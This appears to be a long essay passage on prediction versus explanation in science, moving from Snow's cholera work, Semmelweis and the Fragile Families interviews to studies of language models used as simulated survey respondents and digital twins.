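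Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, look instead at how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it did so only partly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They could then change what the network learned by changing how much of the past it received:

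| Positions the network receives | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Force ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with the long record made better long-range predictions but encoded the force less accurately. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that better prediction does not guarantee better explanation. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, although anyone might try the general idea that only the recent past matters.

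Vafa and colleagues had anticipated the argument based on reading a network's internal activity. They pointed out that many quantities may be readable there, and that this does not show which ones the network relies on in a new task. Anyone applying the network to a new problem needs to know which ones it relies on. Researchers also have to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An astronomer before Newton who had the same network would have had no reason to search it for a force that decreases with the square of the distance.

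### Forecasts for new conditions

Weather forecasting provides better evidence for doing without domain theory. Since 2023, networks trained on past weather have beaten forecasts calculated from the equations of physics. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, in a year later than any of its training data. (The training records owe something to theory, since a physics model fills the gaps between measurements.)

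In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how such networks handle conditions absent from their training data. They trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet, leaving hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 out of the data for some of them, and tested all of them on storms of category 5, the strongest. The versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather as a whole, but the one trained without strong storms from any ocean could not forecast category 5 storms. Versions trained on strong storms from other oceans had some success in the ocean whose strong storms had been left out. So a network can apply a pattern in a new place without any theory, but FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, and its overall accuracy did not reveal this failure.

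Clear tests of this sort are scarcer in social science. A language model called Centaur (2025), tuned on the records of 160 psychology experiments, predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own theories in nearly all of them, but most of these predictions were for experiments it had been tuned on. An older case favours theory. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden forecast how many commuters would use BART, San Francisco's new rail system, from a model of how people weigh the time and cost of each way of travelling. He predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that such a close match was partly luck.

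### Joining the two

Hofman, Watts and colleagues, in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), propose that researchers stop treating prediction and explanation as rivals. They sort research by whether it concentrates on particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it deals with a stable situation or a changed one. The pay equation could serve in all four kinds:

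| | Situation stays the same | Situation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Focus on particular causes** | Descriptive: how pay differs between workers with eleven and twelve years of school | Explanatory: how much an extra year raises pay |
| **Focus on outcomes** | Predictive: the pay of a worker outside the sample | Integrative: everybody's pay after the government raises the leaving age |

Hofman and colleagues think that integrative modelling is rare and deserves more attention. According to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, they recommend testing models across different domains and labelling each study by type. They also want researchers to register analyses before running them, as some experimenters do, and to hold contests for explanatory models, like the one on Fragile Families.

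Their example of integrative modelling is a 2020 study by Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths of people's judgements about whom a driverless car should hit. The data were millions of answers from an online game. Individual answers are noisy, so a simple theory's largest errors are often on odd answers that nobody could have predicted. To improve their theory, Agrawal and colleagues first trained a flexible network with little built-in theory on the answers, then compared the theory with the network's predictions. The remaining gaps pointed to principles that the theory lacked, and they added these and repeated the comparison.

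A method like this does not settle whether domain theory is necessary when policy changes. Settling that would require fitting both kinds of model to data from before a change and comparing their forecasts of what happens after it. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin carried out the theory-based half of this test on the Mexican programme that paid parents to keep their children at school. They fitted a model of parents' decisions without using any data from after the programme began, and its forecasts tracked the effects that a randomised trial had found. The old data contained no grants, so Todd and Wolpin assumed that a grant lowers the cost of schooling in much the same way as a fall in the wages a child could earn. An algorithm that looked only for patterns in those data would have had no variable for the grant.

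Such an algorithm could compete with models of parents' decisions if it were trained on many earlier programmes in other places. A fair test would compare forecasts registered in advance for several new programmes, and would include a simple benchmark such as the average effect of past programmes. If the algorithm did as well as the models on programmes unlike those it was trained on, Cox's objection to Breiman would lose most of its relevance to policy. If it failed mainly on the unfamiliar programmes, as FourCastNet failed on the strongest storms, a government would have good reason to ask for a theory before trying something new.

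## What close study of particular cases adds

Todd and Wolpin could model parents' decisions because economists already had a fair idea of what parents weigh up when deciding whether to keep a child at school. Often nobody has such an idea yet. David Freedman, a mathematical statistician and leading critic of regression in the social sciences, thought that researchers find good ideas mainly by getting to know their subject closely and following up whatever surprises them. *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (2009), a collection of his papers, calls this work "shoe leather", after the epidemiologists who wear out their shoes going from door to door. The classic example is John Snow, the London doctor who worked out in the 1840s and 1850s how cholera spreads.

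### Cholera and London's water

Most doctors at the time blamed cholera on miasma, bad air that rose from filth and river mud. The theory had statistical support. In 1852 William Farr, who compiled England's death statistics, reported that cholera death rates in London's districts fell with height above the Thames, closely following a simple formula. But the low districts had the worst water as well as the worst air, so Farr's figures could not show which one caused the deaths.

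Snow started from single cases. In 1848 a sailor who had just arrived from Hamburg died of cholera in a London lodging house, and the next man to take his room caught it too. Snow noticed that the illness almost always began in the gut, which suggested that patients had swallowed something and passed it on in their faeces. If sewage got into drinking water, one patient could infect people who had never met him. In 1849 Snow compared two back-to-back courts of poor people's houses in south London. Cholera killed many residents of the court where dirty water from the houses ran into the well, but only one person in the other court.

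Snow's best-known enquiry concerned the streets around Broad Street, where cholera killed about 500 people in ten days in 1854, according to Howard Brody. Snow suspected the public pump, and he learned most from the exceptions. A widow several miles away in Hampstead died of cholera although there was none near her. Her family told Snow that she liked the taste of the Broad Street water and had a bottle brought to her every day. A workhouse close to the pump had its own well, and only five of its 535 inmates died. The 70 or so men at the Broad Street brewery drank mostly beer, and none of them died. In each case, people either drank the pump's water without breathing the neighbourhood's air, or breathed the air but drank little or none of the water.

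The most famous part of the story, the removal of the pump handle, is weaker evidence. Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006), in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, count the end of the outbreak soon afterwards as the most dramatic sign that water was the cause. But Snow's figures show that new fatal attacks had already fallen from 143 on 1 September to 12 on 8 September, the day the parish removed the handle. Many residents had fled by then, and Snow admitted that nobody could tell whether the water was still dangerous.

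These cases did not persuade the authorities. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) quotes the official committee on the 1854 epidemic, which found it hard to choose between air and water because both were foul in the worst parts of London. To separate them, Snow needed people who shared the same air but drank different water, and South London had about 300,000 of them. Two companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall and the Lambeth, had once competed for customers there and laid pipes down the same streets. Both drew water from the Thames in the middle of the city until 1852, when the Lambeth company moved its intake upstream, above London's sewage. Snow wrote that this divided people into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge".

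Many tenants did not know which company served them, because their landlords paid the bill. Snow therefore went to the houses where people had died, asked to see receipts, and took samples where there were none. The Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about forty times as much salt as the Lambeth water, so a simple chemical test told them apart. Snow set the deaths from the first seven weeks of the epidemic beside the number of houses that each company had reported to Parliament:

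| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55 |

(Snow printed the last two rates as 37 and 59, but the counts give 38 and 55.) If the water had made no difference, the 1,361 deaths among the two companies' customers would have divided roughly in proportion to the number of houses each company supplied, about 824 and 537.

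The argument used different kinds of evidence at different steps:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One person can give cholera to another | The lodging house and similar cases |
| The poison enters through the mouth | The order in which symptoms appear |
| Water can carry it | The two courts, and the exceptions around Broad Street |
| The two companies' customers were otherwise alike | Knowledge of how the companies had competed and laid their pipes |
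| Which water each victim drank | Enquiries at the door, and the salt test |
| How much the water mattered | Counts of deaths and houses |

Freedman regards this as the best example of a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide people almost as a lottery would. The division was not quite random, because owners or tenants had once chosen between the companies. Snow ignored this because each company served rich and poor, in large houses and small. Nobody could have found that claim about London in the table. It is the same kind of claim as Koopmans's assumption that rain does not affect demand.

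The table is also cruder than Snow's idea, because it counts all the houses each company served, including those in districts where only one company had pipes. Snow did not know how many customers each company had in the shared streets. In 1856 John Simon, a government medical officer, published figures for the whole epidemic. There were 130 deaths per 10,000 people among Southwark and Vauxhall customers and 37 among Lambeth customers, a ratio of 3.5, whereas Snow had found a ratio of more than eight. Snow had expected the gap to narrow as the epidemic went on and more people caught cholera in other ways.

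### Childbed fever in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, began with a table and lacked an idea. The hospital had two maternity clinics and admitted women to one or the other according to the day on which they arrived. *Inferring and Explaining* records that childbed fever killed 260 of the 3,157 mothers in the First Clinic in 1844. The death rates in the two clinics were:

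| Year | First Clinic | Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.7% |

Miasma could hardly explain the gap, since the two clinics were next to each other. Semmelweis tested other differences between the clinics one after another. A priest on his way to dying patients passed through the First Clinic's wards with an attendant ringing a bell, which might have terrified the women. Semmelweis had him come silently by another route. He also had women in the First Clinic give birth on their sides, as they did in the Second. Neither change had any effect.

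Early in 1847 a student's knife pricked the finger of Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka during an autopsy, and he died of an illness that looked just like childbed fever. The First Clinic trained medical students, who came to the wards from the autopsy room after washing their hands only with soap. The Second Clinic trained midwives, who did no autopsies. Brady and colleagues add that before 1839 both clinics taught students and midwives together and had nearly the same death rates. In May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone disinfect their hands with chlorinated lime solution. In 1848 the death rates were 1.27% in the First Clinic and 1.33% in the Second.

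One man's death could not show what was killing hundreds of women, but it gave Semmelweis an idea of what to try next. Comparing the clinics had already narrowed the search, and the later death rates tested his answer. The philosopher Carl Hempel made the story famous in a 1966 textbook, where he presented it as a series of hypotheses and tests. Scholl (2012) argues that Semmelweis used several kinds of causal reasoning and also relied on a mechanism, which fits the facts better than a story about a single flash of insight.

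### Freedman's claim and its limits

*From association to causation* (Freedman 1999) explains why close knowledge of particular cases matters to a statistician. A test is only as good as its assumptions, which, as Koopmans had conceded, an analyst often cannot check on the same data. Freedman thought that social scientists seldom examined these assumptions carefully, and that their use of models to infer causes had not been a success. The alternative he recommended still involves counting. His *On Types of Scientific Inquiry* (2009) describes progress as refuting old ideas, developing better ones and testing both, and argues that qualitative insight contributes to all three.

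The paper also recommends a healthy dose of scepticism, because in the history of both diseases the people who held the wrong theories had also looked closely. Doctors who opened the bodies of women dead of childbed fever found a whitish fluid in the abdomen, and some concluded that it was milk that had gone astray and turned bad. Anyone who walked through the London districts where cholera was worst could smell the bad air that the miasma theory blamed. Snow himself suggested, in the same book that reported the water companies' figures, that people might get malaria by drinking marsh water. He drew that idea from reports of particular cases, as he had the correct one about cholera, but mosquitoes spread malaria. True and false ideas from close observation feel much the same to the person who has them, so they need to be tested afterwards.

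Snow and Semmelweis are also imperfect evidence for the method, because Freedman chose them knowing they had been right, and nobody has counted the doctors who followed up a striking case and were wrong. Both men were also studying very large effects. A cause that multiplies deaths by eight will show up in a simple table once somebody makes the right comparison. Most effects in the social sciences are smaller, and a few interviews are less likely to reveal them. Freedman did not expect many successes. According to the collection's editors, he accepted dozens of causal conclusions from non-experimental data, but not hundreds.

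### Forty families

The Fragile Families contest was a large-scale attempt at prediction, but even its best entry predicted children's school grades poorly. To find out why, Ian Lundberg, Matthew Salganik and their colleagues interviewed some of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Their team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families.

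The researchers took children whose data the contestants had not used to fit their models and divided them into three groups by predicted grades. Within each group they picked mostly children who had done much better or much worse than the best algorithm predicted, along with some whose grades it had got about right. Without the accurately predicted cases, they might have mistaken ordinary family troubles for the cause of unusual results. Two people conducted each interview. One led it without knowing the child's grades, and so could not look for a disaster to explain bad ones. The other knew the grades and added questions at the end.

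In some of the stories, the key events happened after age nine, when the contest's data stopped. Bella (all names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood, and her parents were married and had steady jobs. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who studied online from home, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. During the term measured, he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

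In other cases, the survey had missed something that already existed. Lola's mother was dabbling in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents let the family use their address so that she could attend a better school. Her average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. At age nine, Hennessey had answered on the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In her interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

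No algorithm can make up for such gaps. Suppose two children gave identical answers to every question, but one later averaged 3.75 and the other 1.25. Any method must predict the same grade for both. The best choice is 2.5, which is wrong by 1.25 each time. Only a new question that separates the two children can reduce the error. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), a reply to Lundberg and colleagues, stresses that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information somebody has collected. Lundberg and colleagues already imply this when they say that changing the task can reduce the error they call irreducible, but the reminder is useful because "irreducible" makes the error sound like a fact about the child.

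The obvious hope was that the interviews would turn up a few missing questions that would make the predictions good. They did not. Lola needed a neighbour, another child had a wealthy family in a different state as mentors, and a third had a landlord who built a gym in the basement for him. A survey could ask about each of these, but each seems to have mattered in only a few lives. Adding questions also makes it harder to learn from the answers. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed each to act alone or together with one other, the model would have

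$$1000 + \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 500{,}500$$

coefficients to estimate from 2,121 children.

This negative finding is the most useful result in the study, and a larger contest could not easily have produced it, because contestants can work only with the variables they receive. The explanations of individual grades are less certain. Bella's father's death is a plausible reason for her trouble, but other children lose a parent and keep up their grades, and Bella might have struggled anyway. An interviewer looking back on a life will nearly always find something that could explain how it turned out.

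### Beck's objection

Brady, Collier and Seawright would call Bella's interview a causal-process observation rather than a row in a table. They argued that researchers could "adjoin" such information to a data set. The political scientist Nathaniel Beck doubted that this meant anything. In *Is causal-process observation an oxymoron?* (2005), he asked how anybody observes a causal process and went through their examples.

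One was Susan Stokes's study of why Latin American presidents adopted free-market policies, which compared 38 cases and then looked closely at three presidents. After his election, for instance, Alberto Fujimori of Peru met foreign leaders who, in her account, convinced him that such policies would work. Beck replied that we can learn whom Fujimori met and what those present said, but politicians naturally say that they changed course because they had found better ideas. Even a true account would explain only one decision, and Beck thought social scientists should look for general regularities.

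Another example is the 2000 American presidential election, when television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida while people in the state's western counties were still voting. The economist John Lott ran a regression on turnout in Florida's counties over four elections and concluded that the announcement had cost George W. Bush 10,000 votes. Brady pointed out that the networks made the announcement only ten minutes before those polling stations closed. The stations were open for twelve hours, so if voters arrived evenly through the day, one in 72 would have come in the last ten minutes, or about 4,200 people of all parties. Only some of them would have heard the news, and fewer still would have been Bush supporters who gave up because of it. Brady put the loss at under 100 votes.

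Beck agreed that Brady had won the argument, but said Brady had used ordinary survey evidence and common sense about time to win it. Beck saw no observation of a process in it.

Brady, Collier and Seawright conceded the point about the word. They wrote that researchers infer causation and never observe it directly, whether in an interview or in a regression coefficient, and they were content for readers to say "causal-process information" instead. They denied that such evidence explains only single events, and their strongest example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez found a thin layer of clay in Italy from the time of the extinction, with about 90 times as much of the metal iridium as the earth's crust usually contains. An exploding star could have left the iridium, but it would also have left a kind of plutonium, and there was none. An asteroid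 or comet should have left a crater, and researchers eventually connected the layer with a huge one in Mexico. Scientists have since used such clues to look for a general theory of mass extinctions.

In *Causal Process "Observation"* (2010), Beck repeated that researchers cannot add such information to a data set in any meaningful way, and said that the rest of the advice was good, standard research design. He seems right about the data set, since Brady's fact about the ten minutes did not become a new row in Lott's data. It showed that Lott's regression had to be wrong, whatever its coefficients were. But if this is standard practice, Lott did not follow it in his regression, and the decisive information came from outside the data set. The reply is weaker against Beck's other point, about generality, because Fujimori's conversations provide little evidence about the other 35 cases that Stokes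 did not examine closely.

### From a case to a frequency

Besides suggesting hypotheses and tracing mechanisms, a case can show that a measure is too blunt, as Hennessey's did for the question about closeness. It can also correct the scope of a conclusion. In the autumn of 1847 Semmelweis and his colleagues examined a woman in labour who had a festering cancer, then examined twelve others in the same room after washing their hands only in the ordinary way. Eleven of the twelve died. Semmelweis had blamed matter from dead bodies, but no corpse was involved, so he widened his theory to include any decaying animal matter.

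A set of cases chosen in this way can't show how common something is. Suppose that the algorithm is badly wrong about 10% of families, and that a parent dies in 10% of those families and in 2% of the rest. The true rate of bereavement is then 2.8%. Researchers who interview 30 badly predicted families and 10 others should expect about three bereavements among the 40, or 8%. They can correct for this by giving the 10 other families more weight, but usually none of those 10 will have lost a parent, and the corrected figure will be too low.

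Choosing the 40 families at random would remove the bias but leave the estimate rough. If none of them had lost a parent, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, since $0.93^{40}$ is about 0.05. Asking all 4,242 families one extra survey question would give a much better estimate, and the interviews are a good way to find out which question to ask.

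## Whether AI models of people can stand in for people

Lundberg and colleagues needed 16 researchers to interview 40 families, and asking thousands of families one extra question is expensive too. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have tried the cheaper method of prompting a language model to respond to a survey or an experiment as a described person would, and using the output as if a respondent had given it. People in the field call these simulated respondents a "silicon sample".

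### How a simulated respondent is made

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which contains far more from Americans who argue about politics online than from farmers in Malawi. They then train it to follow instructions, rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Raters mostly like balanced, helpful answers, and the public does not answer surveys that way. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested an OpenAI model trained like this and found that it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. *AI-generated survey data*, one researcher's notes on the literature, recommends models without this later training because they represent the US population better. That advice is based on older models, and it is hard to follow now that the leading companies generally sell only the fully trained versions.

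Next, the researcher describes a person with a line of demographic facts, a first-person paragraph or a whole interview. Small additions can matter a lot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

The model then gives a probability for each answer $a$, conditional on the description $b$. To estimate the public's view, the researcher weights the descriptions by how common such people really are:

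$$P(a) = \sum_b P(a \mid b)\,P(b)$$

Suppose that graduates wrote 80% of the text about some policy, and that 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates favour it. The text is then 64% in favour. If graduates are 40% of the population, weighting by population share gives an estimate of $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. This corrects for how many graduates wrote, but it assumes that the non-graduates who wrote about the policy think like those who didn't, and we cannot check this from the text.

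Finally, the researcher words the question and decides how to turn the output into data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers change with the order and labelling of the options. The effect varies between models. Ferrara (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Minor changes to the persona's format and the game's framing shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused the 76-point shift in one leading model shifted another's rate by one point.

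*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared 252 combinations of model, settings, demographic detail and response scale. Combinations that reproduced one feature of the human data well often reproduced another badly. The immigration teams disagreed after they had received their data, but when respondents are simulated, analysts' choices can change the data itself.

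### Elections and experiments

The idea became popular with *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They wrote a first-person backstory for each of a set of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, using facts such as race, age, sex, party and ideology. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. Its answer matched the real vote for 85% to 89% of people in the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, although its training text ended before the 2020 election. Argyle and colleagues called this kind of match between a model's answers and the patterns in human groups "algorithmic fidelity".

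The backstories included party and ideology, which are almost enough to predict how most Americans vote. Among people who leaned to neither party, GPT-3's predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. So the model had combined well-known facts about parties and voters, and it was much less useful for people whose votes were hard to guess.

Experiments are a harder test, because the researcher wants to know how much a message changes people's answers. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 the experimental materials and descriptions of respondents, and compared its answers between the treated and untreated conditions. In a 2024 draft, the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for studies still unpublished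 when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations were lower in a second collection of very large studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

According to the economist Steve Bickley, who commented on the published version, the model's effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Such an overestimate need not lower the correlation between predicted and real effects, since predictions of 4, 8 and 12 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 2, 4 and 6. But it can mislead researchers planning experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, a researcher needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each group. If the true effect is 0.2, that is 400 people per group. A researcher who trusts a simulated effect of 0.4 will recruit only 100 per group, and the experiment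 will detect the real effect only about 29% of the time.

GPT-4 also did worse on effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Deaton and Cartwright's support factors are interactions of this kind, so a simulation is weaker on what a government needs to know before copying a programme from elsewhere.

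### Groups without individuals

In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the characteristics of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election studies and asked it how warmly each person felt towards various social and political groups. The simulated answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less. When they ran the same regressions on both sets of answers, 48% of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results three months later.

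Simulated answers that vary too little distort comparisons between groups even when every average is right. Suppose that Democrats rate a group at 60 on average and Republicans at 40, with a standard deviation of 25 within each party. The parties are then 0.8 standard deviations apart, and many Republicans rate the group higher than many Democrats do. If the simulated answers have the same averages but a standard deviation of 10, the parties are 2 standard deviations apart and overlap much less. Quetelet treated the differences between individual soldiers as errors around a type, and a simulation like this goes further by leaving out most of the differences.

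Companies now sell "digital twins", simulations of particular people built from what those people have said about themselves. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared such twins with the people they simulated in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin had the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the underlying model without any personal information. The twins leaned towards stereotypes of the person's group, and in some tasks they behaved more rationally than people do.

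### A thousand interviews

The best evidence that fuller information helps comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. They recruited 1,052 American adults to match the population on age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI voice interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, starting with their life story and asking follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey) and a personality questionnaire, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

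The simulation received some of this material, with the target questions and close substitutes for them removed, and had to pick the person's answer to 150 survey questions:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
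| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible ceiling, since nobody should expect a simulation to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. The baseline is the score from assigning everybody the most common answer. Simulations based on both interview and survey answers cover 67% of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling, those based on the interview alone cover 50%, and those based on demographic facts cover 5%. This measure is more informative than dividing a simulation's score by the ceiling, as some reports do. That division would give the best simulation 92%, but it would also give the baseline 75%.

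An open conversation about a person's life predicted answers as well as a long questionnaire did, which is evidence for the qualitative side of the dispute. The interviews did better on work, religion and well-being, and the questionnaire did better on political attitudes. Park and colleagues think that the model sometimes finds an answer in the transcript and sometimes infers one. For example, it can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The wording of the interviews mattered little, since bullet-point summaries of the facts scored 68.7%. The simulation didn't need the full two hours either, since a random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1%.

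A decision-tree method with no language model scored 72.6% using demographics and the other survey answers. It had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, while the language model did as well without them. A simulation is therefore most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet.

Fuller information also reduced the distortion in the simulated sample but did not remove it. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real figure. The average correlation between two survey items was 0.36 with demographic facts and 0.21 with interviews and surveys, against 0.12 among the participants. A researcher who used even the better simulation to study how opinions are related would find Americans considerably more ideological than they are. In the five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well but overestimated them by a median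 factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with interviews and surveys. Halving the predictions would roughly have corrected the GPT-4 results, but it would not have been enough here.

The interviews did not help the simulations predict how much money people would share with or entrust to a stranger in the games. The simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. How people describe themselves seems to be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake, and the same might be true of other behaviour that surveys only ask about.

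### What a simulation was worth in 2026

Most researchers who use simulated respondents want to know what a whole population thinks, and in 2026 several groups tested how well current models estimate this. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the American pollster Pew Research Center, found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their company sells surveys of human beings, so it has an interest in that result, but Pew's result was similar.

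Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, give the errors a more useful unit. A random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $V/n$, summed over the answer options, where $V$ measures how divided the public is. If a simulation's average squared error is $G$, it is as accurate as a sample of

$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

people. They tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents. If the public splits 60 to 40, then $V = 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and a sample of 23 is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. On 250 poll questions asked after every model's training had ended, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, and even 49 means an error of about 7 points. A poll that interviews a thousand people is usually within two or three. By comparison,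 an answer from some other population to the same question was worth 10.

The best model was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised published results. Memorisation would not undermine the interview study much, because national totals do not show how a particular person answered. The models had less text to learn from in places where people write less online or less in English, and the best was worth only about 13 to 17 respondents on surveys from Africa and Latin America.

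Asking several models does little good. The sixteen models' individual values add up to 207 respondents, but combined they were worth only 25, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Checking whether two models agree will therefore usually fail to reveal a large error.

Giving a model some real answers helps much more. In a set of recent weekly polls, the best model was as informative as 31 respondents without real results, and about 50 when the prompt included the results of half the other questions in the same poll. The gain was greatest for subgroups. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of the public and 70% of women support a law, and a real poll puts the public at 48%. The model's estimate for women may be too high by about the same amount as its estimate for the public.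 Adding its predicted gap of 10 points to the real 48% gives 58% for women and cancels most of the shared error. For subgroups, the best model was as informative as 27 members without real results, about 116 after this correction, and 163 when the prompt contained the real overall result.

### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists also simulate people to find out how the mind works. Centaur began as Llama, an open language model from Meta. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. They then compared it with the untuned Llama and with psychologists' theories for each experiment. The score was the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the participant's actual choice. On new participants, Centaur scored about 0.44, the psychologists' theories 0.56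 and the untuned Llama 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, while the other two gave it about 56–57%.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". A theory of memory includes a mechanism that explains what people store and why they forget it, but Centaur provides no such mechanism. The paper adds that Centaur could probably be tuned to any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them. If so, its fit to human data does not explain how human minds in particular work.

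Other critics tested Centaur outside its training conditions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an instruction to choose one fixed option. A person would have followed it, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than chance, apparently by using patterns in the records. Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in the network that predicted the planets' motion without learning gravity.

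Binz and colleagues had also shown that Centaur predicted choices in experiments with new cover stories and changed structures, so it did more than memorise. They then used it to improve a theory, an approach Agrawal and colleagues had taken with judgements about driverless cars. For an experiment in which people chose between products using experts' ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory missed, and arrived at a short formula that predicted choices about as well as Centaur. This is good evidence that such a model can be useful to psychology. It also supports much of the critics' case, because the explanation was in the formula, which a person could read and dispute.

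### A measurement, a theory or a summary

A poll is a measurement because its result depends on what people think now. If half the public changed their minds tonight, tomorrow's poll would differ, but a model that finished training in the spring would keep giving the same answers. Adding new poll results to the prompt makes the model's answers depend partly on current opinion, and adding a new interview does the same for one person's views. Without such material, a simulated survey does not measure current opinion, even when it is accurate.

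An AI model's estimate of public opinion may still be a forecast. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and points out that nobody has to talk to voters to predict an election. Anyone can check an election forecast against the count of ballots. There is no such count for the public's view of a new tax, and a survey is usually the only evidence of it. Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion, according to Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

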